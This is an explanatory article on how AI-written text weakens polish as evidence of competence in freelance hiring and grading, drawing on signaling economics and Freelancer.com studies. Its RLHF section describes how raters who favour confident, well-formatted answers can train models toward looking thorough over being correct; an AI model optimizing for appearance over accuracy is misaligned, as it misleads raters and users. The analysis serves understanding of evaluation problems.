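# When polished output stops signaling competence: what happens to hiring, grading and the rating of AI

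## What evaluators learn from polished work

Polish is the surface quality of a piece of work, meaning its fluency, format, length, confident tone and fit to the request, rather than its correctness or usefulness. Employers, teachers and peer reviewers want to judge competence, such as the ability to do a job, understand a subject or give correct answers, and they have long treated polish as evidence of it. Language models like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, weaken that evidence because they produce polished text in seconds and at almost no cost. Developers face a similar problem when they train these models, because they rely partly on the judgments of people who read AI answers and may also mistake polish for quality.

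Freelancer.com, where firms and individuals hire remote workers for short digital jobs, illustrates the evaluator's position. An employer posts a description and a price range, and workers reply with a price bid and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines about 61,000 such posts for coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. The average post drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. In the later period, half of all applications arrived within about nine minutes of the post going up, and proposals averaged 111 words. An employer who read every proposal would read about 7,000 words to fill a job for which the winning bid averaged $108.

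The employer also sees each applicant's ratings, reviews, completion rate and country, and the platform ranks applicants mostly by their reputation and past performance on the site. But only the bid and the proposal respond to the particular job post, and about a fifth of applications in the later period came from workers whom nobody had yet hired there. Any information beyond the bid is very useful to the employer at that moment, as Galdin explained in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Since April 2023, some paying members have also had a tool that drafts a proposal in one click from the job description and the worker's profile, and employers cannot see who used it.

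The proposal is a signal, something evaluators can observe and use to infer a quality they cannot. Spence (1973) brought the idea into economics in *Job Market Signaling*, using "signals" only for attributes people can change, such as education, and "indices" for fixed ones, such as age. Spence also compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays first and finds out later what the worker can do. Signals matter because they shift the odds the employer assigns beforehand. An evaluation system consists of an evaluator, the work on view and the decision that depends on it. Hiring from proposals and grading essays are both examples.

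A firm that orders a brochure wants fluent text, and it loses nothing if a machine can write that text equally well. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish this interest in the output from an evidentiary use of text, where readers value a document for what it reveals about its producer. They add that some writing has a formative use: a teacher assigns an essay partly because writing it develops the student's understanding. Weaker signals are a problem for the evidentiary use, though the same essay may serve all three purposes at once.

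### Why polish carried information

A good proposal took effort. The worker had to read the post, work out what the employer wanted and draft a reply. Spence already counted time among the costs of a signal, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, explain why mental effort was an especially credible cost. Technology can make most goods more plentiful, but each person has a limited supply of attention, and attention given to one application cannot go to another. However, according to Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse*, a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest.

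It also took skill, which overlapped with what the employer was looking for. A worker had to know something about payment software to say which product would suit an online shop and where the installation would probably go wrong. Wojtowicz and DeDeo liken this to a "proof of knowledge" in cryptography, in which one party convinces another that it knows something by doing what would be practically impossible without that knowledge. The overlap was never complete, however. Writing clear English is most of a copywriter's job but a small part of a database programmer's, so an employer who gave it too much weight could pass over a good programmer who wrote badly. Spence made the general point that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job and not for others.

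A polished, specific proposal also showed interest. Someone who sends the same text to every employer gives no sign of wanting any particular job, whereas tailoring an application to one post was worth the trouble mainly for a worker who wanted it. Unlike the inference about skill, this one depends on how much people expect to benefit. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe two people who would have to make the same effort but expect different benefits; if only one of them acts, an observer can tell who expects to gain more. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour give the example of a student who writes to a possible adviser about the adviser's research. The email conveys some facts about the student, but the time it took is also a reason to believe that the student is serious.

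AI can remove any one of these grounds and leave the other two in place. An experienced programmer might read a post carefully, note three technical points about it and have a model write the proposal around them. The proposal still reflects the programmer's knowledge and interest, but the employer would be wrong to infer an hour of drafting. A beginner who badly wants the same job might spend an evening questioning a model about payment software and then submit the answers. The effort and interest are genuine, but the expertise came from the model. A competent worker might run a script that sends a tailored proposal to every new post. Each proposal may describe the worker's skills accurately, but none is evidence that the worker cares about that job more than any other.

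Automation had damaged evidence of interest even before language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, received millions of automated submissions when it invited public comments on its net-neutrality rules, which concern the equal treatment of internet traffic. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour observe that this did little harm beyond the burden of sorting the comments if the agency wanted them only for their arguments. But if the agency also wanted evidence that citizens cared enough to write, a comment no longer provided it.

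An employer on Freelancer.com sees only finished proposals, and those from a programmer, a beginner and a script may look much the same. This also hurts workers who write every word themselves. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that the availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence even when the author didn't use it, because the reader cannot tell.

How much AI weakens polished work as evidence of competence depends on who gains most from its help. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) treat the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, the sender's expertise, a boost from AI that varies from person to person, and random noise. An evaluator sees only the total and has to infer the expertise. This gets harder when AI mostly lifts weaker applicants to the level of stronger ones, but it can get easier when experts gain much more from AI than novices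 do. A rise in the average quality of applications is therefore weak evidence that evaluators are better able to pick out experts, and *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) likewise warns that better applications need not lead to better selection.

### Measuring what a signal is worth

Researchers who study hiring judge a selection method by its validity, which is the correlation between the method's scores and later job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, use validity to compare interviews, tests and many other methods. A correlation of 0 means that the scores don't help predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Values in between are hard to picture, so Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, recommend converting them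 to probabilities.

A validity of 0.3 has a fairly simple reading. Pick two applicants at random, and the one with the higher score will turn out to be the better performer about 60% of the time, where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note on the statistic, gives the formula, which assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve:

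probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

When the correlation r is 0.5, the probability is 67%, and when r is 0.8, it is 80%. Liu and colleagues show that this is also the probability that an applicant with an above-average score will become an above-average performer, which is 60% when the validity is 0.3.

Sixty percent falls short of perfect prediction, but Highhouse and Brooks argue in *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes* that perfection is the wrong standard, because much of what determines performance happens after the hire and outside the employer's control. They prefer to compare a method with hiring at random and with what other predictors of behavior achieve. By their benchmarks, a correlation above 0.28 is large.

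A modestly valid signal also becomes more useful as the pool grows. Suppose an employer always hires the top scorer among 63 applicants. Under the bell-curve assumption, a validity of 0.3 makes the typical hire better than about three quarters of the pool. At a validity of 0.1, the typical hire is better than about 59%, and at zero, the typical hire is an average applicant, however carefully the employer read the proposals. Losing even a weak signal can therefore seriously hurt an employer choosing from a long list.

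A selection method's validity depends on who uses it and under what conditions. Employers observe the performance only of the people they hire, whose scores usually vary less than those of all applicants. This narrower range lowers the measured correlation between scores and performance, and Sackett and colleagues devote much of their paper to when researchers should correct for it. Validity that researchers measured when applicants wrote their own material may also not hold once an AI model writes it, and no correction for range addresses that problem.

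### Raters are evaluators too

Raters are people who score or compare AI answers to train or evaluate a model. Their choices enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce the answers that raters would probably prefer. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, but its basic procedure has four steps.

1. A language model that can already write fluently receives a request and produces two or more answers to it.
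2. A rater reads the answers and marks which is better, usually following written guidelines. The developer collects a large number of these comparisons.
3. Engineers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It gives each answer a score. In the usual formula the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first score minus the second. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
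4. The original model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers often add a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

People judge answers in the second step, and the reward model replaces them in the fourth. Its scores are based on which answers raters chose, so they will tend to favor whatever led raters to choose those answers, whether that was being correct or looking thorough.

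A rater might have a few minutes to compare two answers about whether a tenant may withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs. One answer has headings and a confident conclusion, and the other has two plain sentences and a warning that the law varies from place to place. A rater who neither knows housing law nor looks it up is in much the same position as the employer with 63 proposals, because both have little time and must infer from the work a quality they cannot see directly.

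Polish is even weaker evidence in rating AI answers than in hiring. A model can write a fluent wrong answer about as easily as a fluent right one, so fluency shows no special effort. It also shows nothing like an applicant's interest in a job. Fluency may still be some evidence of skill, because models that write better often know more, but that helps little when comparing two fluent answers from the same model.

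The main difference between hiring and rating AI is that a rater's choices help shape the model being judged. An employer compares many people of differing ability, and picking the wrong proposal does not change their abilities. If raters systematically prefer confident answers, however, training will push the model toward confidence, whether or not its answers become more accurate. Raters will then be comparing answers from a model that their earlier preferences have changed.

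Employers' choices also have some influence of this kind. In Spence's account, employers revise their beliefs about signals as they learn from the people they hire, and the next applicants adjust to the new terms. But an employer on Freelancer.com eventually receives the software and can see whether it runs. The person rating the two answers about rent will usually never hear what happened to a tenant who followed one, and the comparison goes into the training data either way.

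## When a costly signal works and when it stops working

In Spence's 1973 model, a signal can sort workers even if acquiring it makes nobody better at the job. An employer faces two types of worker it cannot tell apart. A low type's work is worth 1 to the employer and a high type's is worth 2. Before applying, workers can acquire a signal at any level y, which could stand for years of schooling or hours spent on a proposal. Level y costs a low type y but a high type only y/2, because abler workers find the same task easier. The employer sets a required level and pays 2 to workers who reach it and 1 to the rest.

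Reaching the required level raises a worker's pay by 1, so workers acquire the signal only if it costs them less than that. If the employer requires 1.5, the signal costs a low type 1.5 and a high type 0.75, so only high types acquire it. This confirms the employer's belief that workers with the signal are high types. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same result. Below 1, low types would acquire the signal too, and above 2, no one would.

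Economists call this a separating outcome, because people of different ability send different signals. In a pooling outcome they send the same signal, so the employer cannot tell them apart. A low-ability worker could also reach 1.5. Galdin and Silbert explain that all workers could improve their chances of being hired by making more effort, but only the abler ones find it worthwhile.

The signal adds nothing to output in this model, so whatever high types spend on it is wasted, and a requirement of 1.9 wastes more than one of 1.1 without revealing anything more. High types can even be worse off than if nobody could signal, so the collapse of a signal is not always bad for able applicants. Suppose three quarters of workers are high types. Without the signal, competing employers would pay everyone the average, 1.75. With it, a high type earns 2 but spends more than 0.5 on the signal, which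 leaves less than 1.5.

### Why cheapness alone does not break the signal

Now suppose a new tool cuts both costs to a tenth, so that level y costs a low type y/10 and a high type y/20. The old requirement of 1.5 no longer separates the two types, because low types can reach it for 0.15. But the employer only has to raise the requirement, and any level between 10 and 20 will work. A requirement of 15, for example, costs low types 1.5 and high types 0.75, the same as the old requirement did before the tool. High types then spend as much as before to produce ten times as much signal, and the employer learns as much as before.

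However, employers have to notice the change before they raise the requirement. Until then, they pay 2 to low types who meet the old one. An employer who fills one post a year may take a long time to notice.

No requirement can separate the two types once their costs are the same. If the tool brings both types' cost to y/10, any requirement below 10 lets everyone in and any requirement above 10 keeps everyone out. With costs of y/10 and y/11, a requirement between 10 and 11 still works in theory, but real workers of the same ability also differ in how much time they have and how badly they want the job. With so narrow a range, small differences of that kind would cause many of them to be misclassified.

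Separation also fails when the scale has a ceiling. Take the tenfold cut again, with costs of y/10 and y/20, and suppose that no signal can go above 5. A proposal can at most address every point in a job post, and an essay can at most earn full marks. Reaching the top now costs low types 0.5 and gains them 1, so both types end up there, even though it still costs low types twice as much as high types. The same ceiling did no harm before the cut, because the requirements that separated the types lay between 1 and 2.

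When there are many types of sender instead of two, a ceiling on claims first makes the highest types hard to tell apart. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyzes senders who want to seem better than they are and whose costs rise the further they exaggerate. When there is a highest possible claim, the lower types still separate, but the highest types pool on the top claims, however costly exaggeration is. As the cost of exaggeration falls, pooling spreads and claims become more inflated. Kartik notes that without a ceiling, full separation is possible even when exaggeration costs almost nothing, because each type can always claim a little more than the one below.

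In Kartik's model, almost everyone exaggerates, but the receiver is still right on average because they expect exaggeration and discount for it. A sender who told the truth would get the same discount and seem worse than they are, as would an applicant who writes a modest letter without help.

### A model of pitches written with AI

In Spence's example, ability matters only because it makes the signal cheaper. In the model from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, expertise raises the quality of a pitch directly:

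s = a + e_n + G·e_g + ε

- s is the quality of the pitch, which the employer sees.
- a is the applicant's effort. It costs the applicant a²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.
- e_n is the applicant's expertise, which the employer wants to know. Its variance, a measure of how widely applicants differ, is σ_n².
- G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. Everyone knows which.
- e_g is the AI boost, the amount by which AI raises this applicant's pitch. Its variance is σ_g².
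- ε is random noise, with variance σ_ε².

The covariance between expertise and AI boost, σ_ng, determines most of the results. It is positive if experts tend to get larger boosts and negative if novices do. Expertise, boost and noise all follow bell curves. The employer knows these overall patterns but not any one applicant's expertise or boost.

From the pitch, the employer forms the best possible estimate of the applicant's expertise. The average loss is the average squared gap between that estimate and the truth:

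average loss = (1 − ρ²)σ_n²

Here ρ is the correlation between expertise and the pitch. A pitch unrelated to expertise leaves the loss at σ_n², the same as if the employer had not read it, and a perfect correlation brings the loss to zero. When AI is available,

ρ² = (σ_n² + σ_ng)² / [σ_n²(σ_n² + 2σ_ng + σ_g² + σ_ε²)]

and without AI the terms in σ_ng and σ_g² drop out.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* uses, as an illustration, a variance of 1 for expertise, 1 for noise and 2 for the AI boost. With these values, the table gives the loss for several covariances. It also gives the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the better pitch has more expertise. This chance follows from ρ by the bell-curve formula for correlations.

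| AI available? | Covariance of expertise and boost | Average loss | Chance that the better pitch comes from the greater expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | 0.50 | 75% |
| Yes | −0.5 | 0.92 | 59% |
| Yes | 0 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Yes | 0.62 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Yes | 1 | 0.33 | 80% |

AI improves screening in this case only if the covariance between expertise and boost is above about 0.62. The largest covariance these variances allow is about 1.41, so the correlation must be above about 0.44, and it is not enough for experts to gain slightly more than novices.

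### Why the covariance decides the outcome

The boost has two parts, one that varies with expertise and one unrelated to it. The first changes how much expertise counts in the pitch, and the second adds noise. At a covariance of 1, expertise counts double, while the variance of everything unrelated to it rises only from 1 to 2. At −0.5, expertise counts half as much, and the unrelated variance rises to 2.75.

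When the covariance is zero, AI helps experts and novices equally on average, yet the loss still rises by half. Expertise affects pitches as much as before, but the variance unrelated to expertise triples. Some applicants may be good at prompting or pay for a better model, and the employer cannot distinguish their pitches from those of people who know the subject. The loss rises because AI helps some applicants more than others. If it raised every pitch by the same amount, σ_g² would be zero and the employer could subtract the boost, leaving the loss at 0.50. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* points out that the boost can also represent the employer's uncertainty about whether an applicant used AI at all. On that reading, a mixture of users and non-users is enough to make pitches less informative.

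The covariance above which AI helps is

σ₊ = σ_n²/(σ_n² + σ_ε²) × (√(σ_ε⁴ + σ_g²(σ_n² + σ_ε²)) − σ_ε²)

The cutoff depends heavily on how well unaided pitches revealed expertise. If noise had a variance of 4 instead of 1, so that an unaided pitch was mostly luck, the cutoff would fall from 0.62 to 0.22. With no noise, an unaided pitch would reveal expertise perfectly and AI could not improve on it. A more even boost also lowers the cutoff. AI is therefore most likely to help evaluators where the old signal was poor and experts gain clearly more from the tool than others do.

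In theory, a strongly negative covariance could help too. If AI improved novices' pitches so much that better pitches indicated less expertise, an employer who knew this could reverse the ranking. In the worked case, this would require a covariance below −1.62, but the variances allow nothing lower than −1.41. With the same expertise and noise, the variance of the boost would have to exceed 4 for this to be possible. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* also treats this case as unlikely in practice, since AI would have to help novices greatly while doing nothing for experts or even making their pitches worse.

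A large positive covariance is easier to imagine. In an informal demonstration for a popular science program, the presenter Cleo Abram and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E. Abram had no training in art. About 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. AI improved both people's work, but it helped the artist more, because the artist could ask for particular techniques and refer to art history. One artist and one novice are weak evidence, but AI could plausibly help experts more wherever a good result depends on knowing what to ask for and noticing what is wrong.

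It may also apply to people working in a second language. Someone who knows the education business will often know its English vocabulary, even if their general English is weak, and can use it to question a model and correct the answers. A novice with equally weak English will usually know less of that vocabulary. The experiment in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* supports this. Its estimated covariance was positive for people in non-English-speaking countries but slightly negative overall.

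### Who loses, and what the average hides

The loss for an individual applicant can differ greatly from the average. One example, from the worked case with zero covariance, is an applicant whose expertise is two standard deviations above average. Without AI, the employer typically estimates this person's expertise at one standard deviation above average, because a cautious reader attributes part of any excellent pitch to luck. With AI, the estimate falls to half a standard deviation above average, and the expected squared error nearly doubles, from 1.25 to 2.44.

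For an applicant of exactly average expertise, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.19, because an employer who trusts pitches less guesses closer to the average for everyone. The guesses become less accurate for applicants at the extremes, giving outstanding ones too little credit and very weak ones too much.

The loss doesn't depend on how much AI improves pitches on average, because the average boost isn't in the loss formula. Pitches can also become more varied and less informative at the same time, if the new variety has little to do with expertise. In the model, AI increases the variance of pitches unless the covariance is below −σ_g²/2, which is −1 in the worked case. At a covariance of −0.5, the variance rises from 2 to 3 while the loss rises to 0.92. Commentators often worry that AI will make everyone's writing alike, which can also destroy information.

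All these figures assume that the employer knows how much to trust a pitch. An employer who gives pitches as much weight as before does worse. At a covariance of zero, this employer's loss would be 1.00 even after subtracting the average boost, the same as if they had not read the pitches. At a covariance of 1, the loss would stay at 0.50, although AI could have cut it to 0.33. Evaluators need to relearn what a good pitch means, both to benefit from AI where it improves the signal and to limit the damage where it makes the signal worse.

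### Why effort may rise or fall

Applicants in this model work on their pitches because a better pitch raises the employer's estimate of them, and the employer pays them a share r of that estimate. Their best level of effort is

a* = rπ

where π is the weight the employer puts on the pitch, meaning how far one extra point of quality raises the estimate. With AI available, π = (σ_n² + σ_ng)/(σ_n² + 2σ_ng + σ_g² + σ_ε²).

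Everyone has the same reason to work, so everyone chooses the same effort. The employer anticipates this effort and subtracts it, and so is not fooled by it but also learns nothing from it. Still, applicants can't safely do less, because they would look less expert. In Spence's model, by contrast, able workers put in more effort than others, and employers learn from the difference.

A new tool might lead applicants to work less, because a good pitch is easy to produce, or more, because they see a chance to get further ahead. In the model, the direction depends on whether the employer gives the pitch more or less weight. In the worked case with a covariance of zero, that weight falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and effort also halves. Effort rises when unaided pitches are mostly luck and experts gain a lot from AI. For example, with a noise variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, the weight rises from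 0.20 to 0.22.

Effort can fall even when screening improves. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* calls the weight the signal's "informativeness", but the weight and the accuracy of the employer's judgment can move in opposite directions. At a covariance of 1 in the worked case, the loss and the weight both fall from 0.50 to 0.33. Pitches vary more widely with AI. The ranking as a whole is more reliable, but one extra point now indicates less expertise than it did, so it earns the applicant less. Effort falls at every covariance possible in this case, including all those at which screening improves.

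### When skill at gaming gets mixed up with ability

Frankel and Kartik reached a similar result in *Muddled Information* (2019), before ChatGPT was released. People in their model differ in two hidden ways. Their "natural action" is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability determines how easily they can do better than that. As the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, what people do reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

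A simple version appears in Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*:

x = η + mβγ

The evaluator sees x, such as a test score or a credit record. It is the sum of the person's natural action η and their gaming, which depends on their gaming ability γ, the weight β that the evaluator gives to x, and m, which is how easy gaming is or how much people have to gain from it. If mβ is 1, a person with a natural action of 2 and a gaming ability of 1 scores 3, and so does a person with a natural action of 1 and a gaming ability of 2.

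Suppose the two traits are independent and each has a variance of 1. If m is zero, nobody games and the score reveals the natural action perfectly. If m is 2, the evaluator's best weight is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.5, where a loss of 1 would mean that the score was useless. If m is 10, the best weight is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8. The evaluator's growing distrust limits the gaming, which only doubles as m rises fivefold from 2 to 10, but it doesn't prevent the loss of information.

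Spence's signal still worked after a tenfold cut in costs because only one hidden trait affected those costs in his example. The people who found the signal easier to acquire were also the better workers, so raising the required level of the signal could always sort people. Easier gaming does so much damage here because a second trait also makes the signal easier to acquire. Raising the requirement then selects partly for that trait, and the people who meet it may be very able or just very good at meeting requirements.

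The AI boost in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* acts much like gaming ability, except that the boost stays the same size whatever the applicant stands to gain, whereas gaming increases with the stakes. If AI use works more like gaming, a student's ungraded notes may still be a fair guide to what the student understands, while an essay that counts toward a degree is not, even though the same tools are available for both.

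Frankel and Kartik also find that letting more observers see people's actions can leave the original observers worse informed. For example, a school might set a writing exercise to find out which pupils need help. If universities started asking for the results, pupils would have more reason to polish their answers, and the school would learn less from the exercise.

The evaluator can commit in advance to giving the signal less weight than would seem sensible afterwards. People then have less reason to game it, which makes it more informative. Frankel and Kartik show that a small reduction in weight always helps in their linear model, because the gain in information outweighs the harm from underusing the signal. The benefit can be very large or slight, depending on the parameter values. In the example with m at 2, the best commitment lowers the weight from 0.50 to about 0.42 but the loss only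 from 0.50 to about 0.46. The commitment is also hard to keep, since an employer reading applications will be tempted to use everything in them. In a competitive market, nobody can make such a commitment for all employers.

Evidence from Brazil complicates the prediction about stakes. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar students who took the same standardized test either as a school accountability exam, which mattered little to them, or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap in scores between richer and poorer students widened when the stakes were high, as one would expect if richer students did more test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did in college.

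This doesn't refute the theory, because the theory concerns information about natural ability and college results may depend on much else. Preparing for a test may teach something useful, or the students who prepare hardest may also work hardest at university. Some students may also make little effort when a test doesn't count. But the result shows that an evaluator can benefit when a signal mixes ability with the capacity to prepare, if both affect later results. In Brazil, this benefit came with greater inequality.

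### What the models leave out

The most important omission is that employers may want to hire people who use AI well. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* assumes that employers want expertise and regard the AI boost as a distraction, though it acknowledges that this may not hold as AI takes over parts of many jobs. If the person hired will use the same tools at work, skill with AI is part of the competence the employer is trying to judge.

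The conclusion can reverse if the employer cares about expertise and AI boost together, because the job will draw on both. In the worked case at a covariance of zero, a pitch written with AI accounts for 25% of the variation in expertise alone. It accounts for 75% of the variation in what this employer wants, while a pitch written without AI accounts for only 17%. The employer would therefore learn far more by letting applicants use AI than by stopping them. Frankel and Kartik note a similar reversal in their model, where an evaluator who wants to reward gaming ability itself does best by giving the signal more weight rather than less.

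The argument holds only if the two kinds of skill are the same. Getting a model to write an impressive letter about payment software is different from getting it to install the software and noticing when the installation is unsafe. A pitch may reveal the first skill but not the second, which could be measured more directly by a test on a real task with AI allowed.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* may also be too pessimistic about noise. It assumes that AI adds to the pitch but removes none of the noise already in it, though AI is good at removing some of that noise. A programmer whose poor English hides real knowledge has in effect drawn a large negative ε, and a model that corrects the English brings the pitch closer to the programmer's true level. If AI did only this and halved the variance of the noise, the average loss would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, even if experts gained no more than novices.

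The model also leaves out time. Its employer makes one judgment and pays, whereas real employers can later dismiss people who turn out to lack the skills they displayed. The risk of dismissal should discourage some bluffing, especially in long-term jobs, but it will have less effect in work that ends before the employer can judge it.

Real evaluators usually look for several qualities at once, and AI may hide some more than others. A consulting firm that wants both analytical skill and clear writing might find it hard to judge either from letters, or might find that only one is still easy to measure. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* warns that evaluators may then shift their attention to the quality they can still measure, even if it matters less for the job. The model also ranks everyone on a single scale from worse to better, so it leaves out how well a particular worker suits a particular job and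 the interest that a tailored application used to show.

How much the loss of a signal matters also depends on what employers can learn from price. Galdin and Silbert observe that if the ablest workers could also do a job most cheaply, employers could hire the lowest bidder and still get the best person. When good workers charge more, as their estimates suggest they tend to on Freelancer.com, employers need a signal to judge whether a higher bid is worth paying.

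Finally, companies that build writing tools can influence the covariance, as *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* points out, by choosing whom their products help most. A tool that turns a job post into a finished proposal with one click probably does most for people with little to say, because it needs no information from them. A tool that asked applicants about their past projects and built the proposal from their answers would do more for people with good answers, provided that it didn't invent answers for everyone else.

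## Cover letters and pitches: what happened when AI could write them

In theory, AI can make applications either more or less informative, depending mainly on whether experts or novices gain more from it. Two teams of economists have used records from Freelancer.com to study how employers reacted when AI began writing proposals. Other researchers have run experiments with cover letters, pitches and résumés, and some of these experiments compare evaluators' impressions with what the applicants could do.

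### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each of about 1.6 million proposals was tailored to its job post. They had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four were more general, such as relevant experience and clear English. The tailoring criteria counted double, but a proposal got no points for them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

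The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half, so even a well-tailored proposal took little effort. But when a worker spent longer than usual on a proposal, it tended to score higher than that worker's other proposals.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what made employers choose one applicant over another, accounting for bids, reputation, country and how soon each worker found the post. Before ChatGPT, when the average bid was $149, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by about $26. Most of this effect came from the five tailoring criteria. When scored separately, the general criteria, including clear English, had no detectable effect on what employers would pay.

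Employers had good reason to value tailoring. Among the workers they hired, each extra point on the tailoring scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Effort seems to explain much of this, because the link weakened by about 41% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time spent on the proposal. The true links may be stronger, since these figures cover only people who got the job, and a worker hired despite a poor proposal probably had some other strength.

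Galdin and Silbert also estimate that the correlation between tailoring and ability was 0.55. If both follow a bell curve, the better-tailored of two random proposals would come from the abler worker about 68% of the time. The researchers inferred ability from workers' bids and effort rather than measuring it directly, assuming, as Spence did, that effort is easier for abler workers. The estimate depends on that assumption, although the link between effort and five-star ratings gives it some support.

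### Employers stop trusting tailored letters

Freelancer.com launched its one-click writing tool on 19 April 2023. Proposals that workers wrote with it in 2024 scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. In that earlier period, the few proposals with very high scores won jobs up to nearly four times as often as the average proposal.

That advantage shrank quickly. Before ChatGPT, scoring three points higher on the scale raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. The figure began to fall after ChatGPT's release and was about 10% once the platform had its own tool. By the spring and summer of 2024, one standard deviation more tailoring helped an applicant about as much as lowering the bid by $15, down from $26. Scores also varied more by then, so a standard deviation covered more points and the value of each point had fallen by about two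 thirds.

Proposals still differed, but the differences had become less useful. Among workers hired in 2024, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job with a five-star rating, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers cannot see that time, and proposals had become a poor guide to it. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring.

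In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the tool's launch more closely. Their data cover 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites, from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many words a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. This measure is much cruder than a language model's judgment, but it also predicted hiring before the launch. Both measures lost much of their predictive power afterward, so the decline is less likely to be a quirk of one scoring method.

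Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare 3,853 workers with access to 14,395 without. They used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much more an outcome changed for the group that gained access than for the group that did not. That extra change is the effect of access if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Workers with access bid far more often, about 19 times in an active week compared with twice for the others, but the two groups' letters were about equally tailored before the launch.

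OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one originally behind ChatGPT, five weeks before the launch, and it may have affected the two groups differently. Cui and colleagues assume that any such difference had settled within a month. On that assumption, access to the tool made letters 0.16 standard deviations more tailored on average, counting the many letters that workers with access wrote without it. The estimated effect on letters written with the tool was 1.31 standard deviations.

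Workers whose earlier letters had been more generic gained more from access. A worker whose past letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much. In the terms of the model of AI-written pitches, the boost went mostly to people with weaker signals. They weren't necessarily less able, because a good programmer may always have sent generic letters.

Better letters did not clearly bring more interest from employers. In an earlier version of their paper, Cui and colleagues reported that the tool increased callbacks, in which an employer opens a private conversation with the applicant. In the November 2026 version, they still estimate a 5.2% increase from access to the tool, but they treat it as only suggestive because fairly small departures from the assumption of equal trends could explain it.

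After the launch, each unit of tailoring also raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 52% less than before, and tailoring was no longer linked to job offers. This evidence is weaker than that on the letters themselves, because it compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no similar market that lacked the tool as a control. Still, the callback benefit fell in the first month and stayed lower until the data ended.

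The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, and by 36% even for letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they may have become suspicious of every well-tailored letter. Some workers who didn't use the tool may also have used ChatGPT, which the platform's records would not show. The larger fall for letters written with the tool suggests that employers sometimes recognized its style.

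Experienced employers reacted more strongly. The link fell by 51% for those who had hired on the platform before the launch and by 29% for the rest. An employer who has read many ordinary applications is better placed to notice a sudden improvement.

These percentage changes are large, but tailoring was never decisive. Before the launch, a bid whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored was 17% more likely to win the job, but the average bid won only about 0.6% of the time. Tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks that other features of the bid didn't explain, and about 0.01% after the launch.

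As tailoring lost influence, the link between an applicant's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no such change for job offers, so employers seem to have started relying more on reputation when deciding whom to talk to, but not when making the final choice.

### A simulated market and the real one

Galdin and Silbert's most striking figures come from a simulation, not from data on what happened after ChatGPT's release. They used their estimates from before the release to calculate how the same market would work if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, writing a proposal takes no effort, workers compete only on price, and employers judge ability from reputation, country and time of arrival. Everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT.

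Under these conditions, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103. The most able workers tend to have higher costs, so they cannot easily compete on price alone. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most and are hired 24% less often.

In the simulation, employers as a group lose almost nothing, because lower pay makes up for the lower ability of the people they hire. Workers' total gains from the market fall by 4%, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. The share of job posts that lead to a hire falls only slightly, from 40.9% to 40.2%.

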